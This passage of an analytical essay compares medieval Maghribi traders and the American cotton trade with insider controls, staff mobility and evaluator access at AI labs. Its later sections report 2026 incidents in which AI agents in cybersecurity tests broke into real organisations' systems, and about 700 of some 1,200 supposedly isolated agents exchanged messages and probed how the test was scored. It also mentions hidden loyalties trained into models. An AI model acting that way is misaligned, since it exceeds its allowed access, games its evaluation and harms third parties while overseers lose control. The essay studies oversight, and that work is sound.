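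So the wage rises with outside income, the gain from cheating, the rate of forced separation and a cheat's chance of new work. It falls with patience and an honest agent's chance of new work. Greif proved that these directions hold in general. Harbord's version leaves out a cheat's chance of new work. The last two rows include it, assuming that a merchant who takes on a cheat treats him like anyone else.

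In the last row, only the victim punishes, and the wage is more than three times as high. A merchant who gains 5 per period from having an agent would hire at 2.05 but not at 6.76. Multilateral punishment therefore makes possible some trade that wouldn't otherwise happen, and no one has to be punished as long as the threat is believable.

The threat of a boycott is believable if merchants who lost nothing still have a reason to turn a cheat away. In Greif's model they do, because a cheat costs more to employ. He expects nobody else to hire him, so if he loses this job through bad luck he will be out of work for good, and he therefore has less to gain from keeping it. With the numbers above, he needs 3.52 per period to stay honest, against 2.05 for an agent with a clean name. Merchants avoid him out of self-interest, so nobody has to order a boycott or punish the merchants who ignore it.

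This argument needs τ to be above zero. If agents lost their jobs only by cheating, honest agents and cheats would need the same wage, 1.9, and a merchant would have no reason to prefer the honest one. The argument also depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they all expect other merchants to hire cheats, a cheat costs no more to hire than anyone else, so they do hire him, and the expectation proves correct. Greif calls this expectation individualist, and the expectation that other merchants will refuse to hire cheats collectivist. He thinks the merchants of medieval Genoa held the individualist one and relied on their courts as a result.

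Harbord found that the model explains why a merchant wouldn't hire a cheat, but not why the merchant he cheated would fire him. The model assumes that all agents are equally tempted, so the merchant learns nothing about the agent's character from the offence. If replacing the agent costs anything at all, the merchant does better to keep him. Agents would foresee this and all cheat.

Harbord's repair draws on Greif's own evidence that the traders shunned a cheat only until he paid compensation. In Harbord's version, an agent who cheats keeps his place by paying at least what he gained, and he pays because permanent unemployment would cost him more. When merchants sometimes make mistakes about who cheated, this works better than permanent exclusion, which gradually removes useful agents from the trade. But it also gives merchants a reason to invent offences, since they can expect compensation.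 Harbord suggests that this is why the Maghribis let traders cheat a merchant who was himself accused of cheating.

Compensation for a breach of insider controls would be hard to arrange. An engineer who sold a copy of the weights could give the money back, but the buyer would still have the weights.

### Did the traders need courts?

*Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie 2008) re-examines the same letters and concludes that the coalition never existed. It describes Maghribi traders who sued one another over unpaid loans in Jewish courts, asked Muslim judges to draw up deeds, and in some cases got the authorities to send soldiers to a debtor. Gil thought that nearly all the traders' business associations rested on a deed from a court. The traders also had partners outside the group. The trader Ibn Awkal sold flax through many Muslim as well as Jewish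 agents, and he could not have trusted the Muslim agents if only the coalition kept agents honest.

They also doubted that news travelled well enough. Letters took months to cross the Mediterranean, and two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. The news that did arrive was often disputed. Several letters contain complaints about false rumours, and in one an agent protests that his principal should have known him better than to believe them. Khalluf ben Musa, a trader in Palermo, had evidently heard gossip about his partner in Alexandria and hired him anyway. He told the partner that he would never have gone into business with him had he listened to what people said.

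Greif uses the same two men to argue the opposite. Khalluf once sold his partner's pepper at a low price, then sold his own at a higher one, and shared the extra profit although no law obliged him to. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation among the other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted a smooth end to a partnership he disliked. The letter fits both readings, and Khalluf may have had both motives.

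The published version of Edwards and Ogilvie's critique, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), took a more moderate position. It accepted that some of the traders had a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally, but said that this web had no clear membership and was not exclusive. It still held that none of the cases Greif had cited showed a coalition, and that the traders combined reputation with courts much as European merchants did. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif emphasizes the change. In 2008 his critics had called the legal system the traders' main means of enforcement, but by the final version they said that too few documents survived to show how much the courts mattered.

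Greif's reply was long and angry. Of the 818 documents that Gil published on known traders, only 26 are court records, and most of the rest are letters. He says the sources his critics cited contain at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents that reached a court, and one of the four appears thirteen times in the footnotes. Jewish courts heard all four, and Greif found no case of a Muslim court ruling on a dispute between a Maghribi merchant and an agent. He counts between six and ten Muslim agents in the same sources, against at least 550 Maghribi ones. The model predicts a few outsiders, because a merchant will accept a less reliable agent if the profit is large enough.

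He also concedes that courts registered agreements, settled debts, helped define what counted as cheating, and made cheating public. He had never claimed that the traders avoided courts.

The count of four cases doesn't show how much courts mattered to the traders because, as Greif himself writes, a court that deters cheating well will hear few cases. His better evidence is the contracts the traders chose. About three quarters of their agency relations were "formal friendships", in which each man served the other without pay, and Jewish law gave a merchant less protection against an unpaid agent than against a paid one. People who counted on suing would probably have chosen differently. The letters also suggest that the traders relied little on courts, since about 15 per cent of their content discusses how other traders had behaved, while only about 5 per cent of the letters mention a legal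 dispute.

On this evidence, Greif is still right that news of bad conduct travelled, that people who had lost nothing themselves acted on it at least sometimes, and that the courts were slow and weak in disputes over agents. In one of the four cases, a merchant waited about ten years for his partner to send accounts before going to court. Edwards and Ogilvie are right that the group had fuzzy edges, that its news was unreliable, and that formal records supported much of the trade. The letters don't show that reputation alone could have sustained the trade, though Greif mostly doesn't claim that it could.

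The four cases also help show when reputation fails. In one, a trader sent his brother to Fustat with a large stock of goods, and the brother became the student of an alchemist who then absconded, leaving large debts. Greif observes that the brother saw his future in alchemy and was carrying an unusually large sum. In the case of the ten-year wait, the partner was making big profits from trade with the Byzantines. Both men had a lot to gain, and at least one no longer cared what Maghribi merchants thought of him.

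### Staff who can leave

A lab that gives an engineer access to its model weights is in roughly the merchant's position. It cannot watch everything he does with them, and it relies partly on his wish to keep working.

The pay is high. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That summer Meta had tried to hire dozens of researchers from its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta executives said he was exaggerating, but nobody disputed that a few packages were enormous. In the model, a high wage makes honesty more attractive, as long as the engineer expects to keep earning it.

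High pay also weakens the incentive to stay honest once an engineer has saved enough of it. Someone with $10 million in the bank can live well without any lab's approval, much like someone with a higher outside income. In the example, doubling the outside income w raised the wage that keeps an agent honest from 2.05 to 2.93. Unvested stock avoids this problem because an employee would lose it if he were fired.

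Turnover is high too, though less so than the headlines about poaching suggest. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's new hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. These rates imply that roughly 11 per cent of recent hires leave Anthropic each year and about 18 per cent leave OpenAI. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. All these figures are estimates from public career profiles, and the labs have grown a great deal since 2025.

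Whether turnover weakens honesty depends on who punishes dishonesty. Suppose that δ for an OpenAI engineer is just the chance that he stays another year, about 0.82. He can then expect to stay about four and a half more years. If only OpenAI punished him, it could deter a gain of up to four and a half times his annual loss from dismissal. But most people who leave one lab stay in the same industry. If the chance of still working in the industry next year is 0.95, he can expect to stay in it for 19 more years, and the industry as a whole can deter gains more than four times as large for the same annual loss. An engineer who changes labs usually remains in the group that can punish him, as a Maghribi agent did when he changed merchants.

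California law encourages this movement. Since 1872, Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code has voided almost any agreement that stops a person from working for a competitor, and a law that took effect in 2024 extends this to agreements signed in other states. An engineer can leave one San Francisco lab on a Friday and start at another on Monday. By contrast, Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some departing staff in London to non-compete terms of six months to a year, on full pay.

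The California rule raises h, an honest worker's chance of new work. By itself this should make people more honest, since a good reputation is worth more when it quickly leads to another job. In the table, cutting h from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the necessary wage from 2.05 to 2.67. But the same rule makes it equally easy to hire a cheat. If his chance of new work rises to match the honest worker's, the necessary wage rises to 6.76, a much bigger change. Free movement of staff therefore makes it matter more whether rival labs would turn away someone they knew had broken insider controls.

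### Would a rival hire a known offender?

Nobody has good data on this, and the few public cases mostly concern trade secrets. Still, they suggest that what a lab says against a former employee carries little weight.

In January 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines parted ways with its chief technology officer, and OpenAI announced within about an hour that it had hired him. According to press reports, people at Thinking Machines accused him of sharing confidential information with competitors. Reporters could not verify the accusation, and OpenAI told its staff that it did not share the start-up's concerns. Whether the accusation was true matters little here, because it did not prevent the hire, and Khalluf treated the gossip about his partner in the same way.

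xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. The court acted first, though OpenAI may well have decided against employing him anyway.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless safety document with outside researchers, and that he had annoyed managers by warning the board about poor security. He then wrote a widely read series of essays and started an investment fund that raised large sums. Many people in the field evidently thought he had done nothing wrong, or had even done something right. Multilateral punishment requires the group to agree about what counts as defection, and lab staff probably don't agree about leaks.

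Labs might agree more about insider controls. An engineer who sells weights to a foreign government, or plants a hidden loyalty in a model, is a danger to any rival that hires him, because it has to give him access to its own systems. His new colleagues may refuse to work with him, and large customers and government agencies would also question the hire. A lab therefore has a selfish reason not to hire someone who has committed such an offence, as Greif's model requires. That reason is stronger than in the model, where a cheat is no more dishonest than anyone else.

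A rival lab might still hire an engineer fired for a lesser breach, such as switching off some logging to finish an experiment or lending a colleague his credentials. It could regard this as a paperwork offence by a brilliant person. In the worked example, the cheat needed 3.52 per period to stay honest and the clean agent 2.05, so a merchant would still hire the cheat if his work was worth at least 1.47 more. Judging by Meta's offers, the gaps in value between AI researchers are proportionally much larger. The threat of exclusion is probably weakest for the most talented people, who are also likely to have the widest access.

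Offenders can also go elsewhere. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. While still at Google he had taken a senior role at a start-up in China and founded his own company there. Being shunned by his American colleagues would not have affected those plans, and prosecutors eventually stopped him.

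Exclusion also works only if the next employer hears about the offense. Mobility probably helps, because a hiring manager can usually find one of the candidate's former colleagues on staff to ask. These conversations are the industry's closest equivalent to the Maghribi letters. Formal channels are much less informative. Many American companies will confirm only a former employee's job title and dates, because they fear a defamation suit. A lab might also prefer to let an offender resign quietly, with both sides agreeing not to discuss it, rather than tell its investors and customers that its controls had failed. The next employer would then learn only that the person had left.

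Accusations can also be false. Abun cleared his name and still could not rebuild his business. If colleagues pass on accusations freely, some innocent people will lose their careers, and some employers will start accusing anyone who resigns. Rivals will then discount accusations, including true ones. The Maghribis had respected elders who went through the accounts and proposed a settlement, and courts that could at least establish the facts in public. Nothing comparable exists for a dispute between an engineer and a lab over whether he broke a security rule.

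None of this affects a chief executive very directly, since he is not looking for a job at a rival and may have founded the company. But mobility makes it easier for his staff to refuse him. An engineer who is told to stop the logging can refuse and have another offer within days, and because California voids non-compete agreements, his employer can't block the move. Among the Maghribi traders, a cheat lost the protection of the group, and a similar rule would be useful among labs. If rival labs made it known that they would hire people who had broken a confidentiality agreement to expose a leader's misuse of a model, those people would risk much less by exposing it. As far as outsiders can tell, no lab has promised this. Each has a reason to hesitate, because it has secrets of its own and would be hiring someone who had disclosed an employer's.

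### The final round

In the final round of dealing, no future loss can deter cheating. Cooperation unravels when everyone knows which round is the last. Real people seldom know the date, but they sense when the end is near, and this is enough to lower δ.

Final rounds are common among lab staff. An engineer might be about to retire, return to a country where no American lab's opinion matters, or start a company with his own money, and his employer will often not know. Similarly, the trader's brother in Fustat had apparently made up his mind about alchemy before anyone who had trusted him with goods found out.

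The worry with the labs is that they will all reach a final round together. Many people at the labs think AI systems could soon do most of the work of improving AI, and that one company might then pull ahead and never lose its lead. If a lab's leaders believe this, they will doubt that there will be later rounds in which rivals could punish them.

With δ at 0.9 and certain detection, rivals who can take 10 a year from a lab can deter it from defecting for gains of up to 90. Suppose the lab's leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody wins decisively and the old relationships stop mattering. Then δ becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the limit falls to about 43. If they put the chance at 30 per cent, δ is 0.63 and the limit is 17. The limit falls even if they are wrong, because the calculation depends only on what they believe. A lab that thinks it is about to lose for good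 has as little reason to protect its name as one that expects to win. The gain from defecting would probably also be larger in such a period.

Cooperation also depends on what each lab believes its rivals expect. A lab whose leaders expect many more rounds may still stop cooperating if it believes its rivals expect the last round soon, because it then expects them to defect first. Talk of a decisive moment could therefore weaken cooperation even if no such moment ever arrives.

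The strong version of this argument is open to doubt. Leads have been short so far, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic repeatedly overtaking one another, and a lab that expected a permanent victory but got a six-month lead would still have to deal with angry rivals. Governments and courts would also remain, and even a company far ahead in AI can depend on electricity, chips and the permission of the country it operates in. A final round might end dealings between labs but not with the state, so it weakens enforcement by rivals much more than enforcement by the state. It may also weaken enforcement by staff less, because employees will live among the same friends whichever company wins, unless they expect to become so rich that they don't need those friends.

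Anthropic's February 2026 change to its pause pledge is the clearest public case of a lab adjusting its restraint to its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. A later version allowed it to lower the safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without them. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly.

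Game theory partly supports him. A player who cooperates whatever the others do gives them no reason to cooperate, and in a prisoner's dilemma they will take advantage of that player. The strategies that sustain cooperation, such as grim trigger, are conditional on what the others do.

But a promise to pause when well ahead depends on how far behind the rivals are. Under grim trigger, each side's restraint depends on the other's conduct, so a rival who holds back can expect restraint in return. If every lab promised to pause when well ahead, none would pause in a close race, even if each would gladly have paused along with the rest. If one lab had a large lead, it alone would pause, and only until the others had closed the gap. A rule under which each lab paused if the others did could hold in a close race, if the labs could see whether the others had really paused.

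Anthropic might fairly answer that it cannot offer such a rule alone, and that nobody had shown any sign of accepting it. In the same revision, the company committed to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, which rivals and critics can check. But when competition got harder, it changed a commitment it had presented as binding, and other labs will have drawn conclusions about how far to trust any lab's promises close to the end.

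The pledge concerned the pace of development, and insider controls are easier to keep than a pause. A two-person rule on copying weights might take an engineering team a few hours a week, while a pause could lose a company its position. A lab under pressure would therefore give up the pause first. It might later drop some controls too if it came to think that a few weeks would decide the race, because logging and second approvals slow down the people whose speed would matter most then. An executive who wanted the controls gone for his own reasons could use the race as a justification.

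## Observable defection, from the cotton trade to secret AI development

Economists call conduct *observable* if the parties or their group can see it, and *verifiable* if somebody can prove it to a tribunal. Gossip and refusals to deal require only that conduct be observable, while courts and arbitrators require that it be verifiable. For example, an executive at an AI lab who drops an internal control while racing competitors can say that he did it to save time. His staff may know this is false and still be unable to prove it to a board or a court.

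Conduct can be observable to other firms without being verifiable by a court or arbitrator, and vice versa. Suppose a cotton truck reaches a textile mill an hour after closing on a Friday, and the loading manager, who is still at his desk, makes the driver wait until Monday out of spite. The merchant who sent the truck may well know why, but he could hardly prove spite to an arbitrator. By contrast, a court could rely on an AI lab's access log, which records who used which model and when, but rival labs never see it.

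Even when everyone can see a bad outcome, they may not know its cause. Late cotton may mean that the merchant sold the promised bales to a higher bidder, or that a truck broke down. A gap in an access log may mean that a manager ordered the logging off, or that a disk filled up. The others have noticed a breach, in the sense that p measures, only once they can tell it from an accident.

### How the cotton trade kept itself informed

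*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) examines how American cotton merchants and the mills they supply handle both problems. Bernstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, read the files of the trade's two main tribunals, along with briefs, letters and the minutes of association meetings. She and her assistants also interviewed merchants, mill buyers and association executives by telephone, and surveyed merchants and mills in 1997. Many of these people were proud of their trade and probably described it at its best, but the case files are a partial check on their accounts.

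The cotton trade had almost entirely left the state's courts and sales law, and had run its own private legal system since the mid-nineteenth century. The merchants' and mills' associations jointly adopted the Southern Mill Rules, which covered 75 to 80 per cent of the cotton that American mills bought. Merchants dealing with each other mostly used the rules of a regional association or of the Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose member firms, about ninety of them, handled about three quarters of the American trade.

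The Memphis rules and the Southern Mill Rules both make a breach easy to verify. A mill has ten business days to complain about quality. A seller who delivers late under the Memphis rules owes at least ten cents per bale per day. The word "reasonable" appears throughout the state's sales law but only once in the Southern Mill Rules. Damages under those rules are also simple. The victim of a broken contract gets the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus half a cent per pound. This is usually somewhat less than his real loss, but he can collect it without revealing his profit margins or his other customers' names. A tribunal for AI labs would need something similar, since no lab will bring a complaint if it has to reveal its own secrets to do so.

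The associations' Board of Appeals decides disputes between merchants and mills. Each side's association appoints one arbitrator. The two arbitrators hold no hearings and work from documents with the parties' names blacked out. The Memphis tribunal has seven arbitrators, who hear witnesses and allow cross-examination. Its cases from 1978 to 1991 took 39 days on average from filing to decision, and the longest took 84. All but four of its 92 decisions between 1944 and 1991 were unanimous.

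The associations send every Board of Appeals opinion to all their members, again without the parties' names. In important cases members soon learned the names through gossip. Bernstein suspects that they liked this arrangement, because opinions often contain signs that a firm is in financial trouble, and members could protect themselves before railroads, truckers and insurers found out. Memphis opinions do name the parties, but the Exchange does not publish them. Diamond dealers keep their arbitrations even more secret. The cotton associations did circulate the names of traders who refused to arbitrate or to obey an award, so all members heard when a trader defied the tribunal, though a trader could lose a dispute fairly quietly.

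Reputation mattered because much about cotton was hard to prove. A description of a single lot covers its grade and over forty other features, and for most of the trade's history a classer judged quality by eye and hand. One trader told Bernstein that millions of dollars of business depended on a thirty-second phone call, and the written confirmation might not arrive for a week or more. Three banks financed most of the merchants, except the very largest, and asked about a borrower's character before setting his interest rate.

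The cotton trade's organisations deliberately brought members together socially. The Memphis Exchange sponsored a debutante ball, golf, a domino tournament and an annual Cotton Carnival, as well as a Cotton Wives Club with a magazine called "Cotton Tales". The regional associations made their conventions family events. A mill's representative compared the trade's gossip to a sewing circle, and a merchant said news of a serious breach spread within a day. The trade's social life also excluded people. The Carnival declined amid accusations of racial and class elitism, and the old cotton exchange in Augusta, Georgia, did not admit women.

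As the old social ties weakened, the associations added formal channels. The American Cotton Shippers Association would ask confidentially about a firm's honesty and finances, and pass on the answer without naming its sources. The Texas association's by-laws required members to report any unsatisfactory transaction. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information resembles these formal channels, but the Forum doesn't require members to report on one another, and it would probably lose members if it tried to.

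### Why traders forgave several lapses

Weather, storage and transport all interfere with cotton, so a careful merchant will sometimes deliver late or send the wrong quality. Bernstein found that traders mostly adjusted. Records of the Memphis cases from 1944 to 1990 show them accepting late payment, extending deadlines and taking substitute goods, often several times, before anyone filed a claim. Punishment was usually limited. Two mills said that after an arbitration they would probably deal with the merchant again, but would wait a season or two first.

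Patience makes sense because a single late shipment is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that one merchant in twenty is a cheat, and that cheats ship late half the time and honest merchants one time in ten. After one late shipment, the chance that the merchant is a cheat is about 21 per cent, so a mill that dropped everybody who shipped late once would be wrong about four times in five. The chance rises to about 57 per cent after two late shipments in a row and about 87 per cent after three.

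For the same reason, gossip about a pattern deters more than gossip about one lapse. Listeners discount a single story, because anyone can have bad luck. Bernstein supposes that one such story would do the offender some amount of harm, X, and argues that three close together would do more than 3X, because each makes the others more believable. Stories told years apart lose this effect, since people forget the early ones and different people hear each. A trader who complains too often or too harshly also gets a reputation for being difficult, and one who makes things up suffers worse. Traders therefore do better to wait and tell one well-supported story about several incidents. Arbitration discourages false rumours, because the victim can ask why his accuser never took him to the tribunal.

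Waiting also gives a trader time to judge intent. It may be impossible to verify whether a single breach was deliberate, and sometimes even the victim can't tell, but a run of cases makes it clearer. One Memphis merchant had been through two arbitrations. In the first, the other man had delivered late without understanding that it mattered, and the merchant didn't tell others about it. In the second, the other party was looking for a loophole to avoid a loss, and the merchant did tell others.

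The tribunals helped by not holding a trader's leniency against him. Under the state's sales law, if a mill accepts late deliveries often enough, a court may treat lateness as part of the bargain. Cotton arbitrators instead enforce the written contract, so a mill can overlook lateness for years and still insist on the exact terms once it thinks a merchant is acting in bad faith. As a result, traders follow flexible understandings that both sides can observe, and fall back on strict rules that an arbitrator can verify.

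Disputes often ended in a settlement, which could keep a merchant's breach from becoming known, a side effect that matters for AI labs. Suppose arbitration would cost a merchant 100 in damages, and the mill could then do him a further 30 of harm by gossiping. He would pay up to 130 to avoid both, and the mill gains by accepting anything over 100. But he will pay more than 100 only if he believes the mill will keep quiet. Bernstein notes that signing a new contract together reassures him, because nobody would believe the mill's complaints about a merchant it still buys from.

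A lab that lets an offending engineer resign quietly makes a similar bargain, but the mill bore most of the loss itself. When the lab keeps quiet about his offense, the next lab to hire him bears the risk, and the public may too.

The Board of Appeals heard only 28 cases between 1975 and 1996, a little over one a year. Bernstein classed 54 per cent as final-round disputes, in which the parties did not mean to deal with each other again, most often because one of them was insolvent, closing an office, changing owners or retiring. In another 18 per cent, a government subsidy programme had made large sums depend on who held the cotton on a particular day, and it was suddenly worth ending a good relationship over one contract. The remaining 27 per cent were mainly factual disputes about late payment and late delivery. (The shares fit 12, 4 and 6 cases out of 22 better than any split of 28, so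 she may have left some cases out of the count.)

These figures don't measure how often cotton traders cheated, because the Board saw only disputes that the parties had failed to settle. They do suggest that cooperation breaks down when future dealings lose their value or an outside event raises the gain from defecting, since one or the other had happened in nearly three quarters of the cases. If labs are similar, breaches will cluster around departures, takeovers and sudden jumps in what a model can do, so monitoring is most needed at those times.

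A mill that forgives two late shipments and drops the merchant at the third does nothing to deter the first two. In the earlier example, with a loss of 10 per period, δ at 0.9 and certain detection, this policy deters a third breach worth up to 90 but no earlier breach, whatever its value. A mill can tolerate a few late truckloads, but a lab cannot overlook a first copy of its weights in the same way, because the engineer may never need to commit a second breach. Cotton traders dropped a partner at once after a severe enough outcome. A lab that can detect copying could reasonably do the same, forgiving a few skipped reviews but treating any unapproved copy of the weights as deliberate until the engineer shows otherwise.

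### What outsiders can see of a lab

A cotton buyer can inspect the bales, and anyone who breaks a cotton contract wrongs a particular person who knows what it promised and has good reason to complain. Many breaches of insider controls have no victim who could recognize the breach. If a chief executive used an unreleased model to plan a campaign against his critics, they would see the campaign but might never guess how he planned it. If an engineer trained a model to have a hidden loyalty, its users might never notice.

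Rival labs and the public mostly learn what a model can do when its developer releases it. Until recently, outside testers tended to start work just before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they are covertly working against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before anyone else has it. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff run it, which a test of the finished model can't reveal.

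Outsiders got their best look yet at several labs at once in early 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Four rivals gave the same outsider access to unreleased systems in the same month, which shows that secrecy about those systems is partly a choice.

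Evaluators do not always get such good terms. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still can't tell whether the approval changed anything.

These exercises concern what AI agents might do. As far as the public record goes, no outsider regularly reads a lab's access logs to check on its staff, and rivals certainly don't. Staff see more because they work beside the people who might misuse a model. But if a lab restricts a project to a handful of people, the rest of the staff can see little more of it than outsiders can.

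### Incidents in 2026 and who disclosed them

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced a break-in. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity test, were the likely culprits (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had also got into real organisations' systems during tests. Anadolu Agency traced the misconfigured tests back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A fourth Anthropic case followed in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026).

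In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The table also includes a smaller incident at Meta, which the technology news site The Information reported in March.

| Incident | Date of event | Date the lab knew | Date made public | Who revealed it |
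|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: an employee followed an AI agent's bad advice and exposed internal data to colleagues with no right to see it | March | Within hours | March | The Information |
| Anthropic: Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the break-in, later for OpenAI's part | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
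| Anthropic: a fourth case of the same kind | Unclear | Unclear | Early September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: 80 incidents in all, as California alleges | Unclear | Unclear | November | California's attorney general |

No comparable incident at Google seems to have become public. That could mean Google had none, or that nobody outside has heard of one.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but still took a week after the attack ended to work out that they were responsible. Anthropic disclosed its own case voluntarily, but more than three months after the earliest of the tests. The California figure is an allegation, and it depends heavily on what the state counts as an incident. If it is even roughly right, outsiders had seen only a small part of what was happening at OpenAI.

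METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR could make this finding about intent, which cotton arbitrators rarely could, because the agents had written so much down.

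The investigation also had limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the three investigators had two days at OpenAI and later got four more. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators stated these limits themselves.

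The incidents are some evidence of how fast labs find out what their AI systems have done and how fast they tell the public, but we can learn little from them about human insiders. People who plan to misuse a model can talk in person, and would not leave tens of thousands of messages for METR to read. An AI agent has no say in whether the lab announces what it did, whereas a chief executive who misuses a model may decide whether the company investigates, what it publishes and when. A lab can also present an agent's misbehaviour as a technical failure that it is working to fix, which is embarrassing but survivable. Misuse by its own leaders would be much harder to explain that way.

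### Human insiders and how they came to light

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of economic espionage in January 2026. Prosecutors said he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when it detected another upload. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files.

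About three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then searched his earlier network activity and found the rest. Camera footage also showed that a colleague, who may have thought he was doing a small favour, had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. The proof had existed for more than a year, but nobody looked for it until news came from outside.

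In February 2026, prosecutors charged three engineers over alleged thefts of trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. According to the prosecutors, Google's security systems had flagged one of them two and a half years earlier, in August 2023, and Google had cut off her access. The secrets mostly concerned processors for phones, not AI models, but the case suggests that automated monitoring can catch an ordinary employee.

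xAI found out faster about the former engineer it sued in 2025. Its complaint puts the copying in late July and its discovery, during a review of security logs, in mid-August. By then he had sold several million dollars' worth of xAI shares and resigned. These are xAI's allegations, and the engineer's side of the story is less well known.

In a case in China, the accusation was sabotage instead of theft. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and later sued him for about eight million yuan, a little over a million dollars. It accused him of deliberately disrupting a research team's model training that summer. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so his colleagues, like a mill with a late shipment, could not easily tell at first whether anyone was to blame. The public heard about the case in October through rumours on Chinese social media.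 ByteDance then confirmed the outline but said the rumours exaggerated the damage. That December, a leading AI conference gave a best-paper award to a paper with Tian as first author. A cotton trader would have found this odd, though the judges were assessing the paper and not his conduct.

In two other cases, neither of which reached court, someone misused access to a model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. Users spotted this within hours because the output was public and absurd. They would have had little to notice if the change had been subtler or had affected only an internal model.

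In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Bloomberg apparently got the story from a member of the group.

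Logs helped expose the thieves, though often late. The misuse of models became known because strangers saw the output or someone in the group talked. As far as anyone has shown, none of these people ran the company they were accused of wronging. They were engineers, an intern, a contractor and somebody at xAI whom the company didn't name, so the cases don't show how an outsider would learn of misuse by a company's leaders. The cases also exclude any theft or misuse that nobody discovered.

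### Letting outside evaluators in

One way to let outsiders see into a lab is to put some of them inside it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with what he called "employee-like access". At the end of that month, the leading American labs signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. No statute backs either promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if labs ignored their findings.

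Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. An evaluator whose firm sells Anthropic's products has something to lose by embarrassing Anthropic. Because the public knows this, it will give a favourable report less weight than the report may deserve.

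The arrangement with METR looks stronger. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator and said it was talking to others, including Hugging Face. It accepted that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess.

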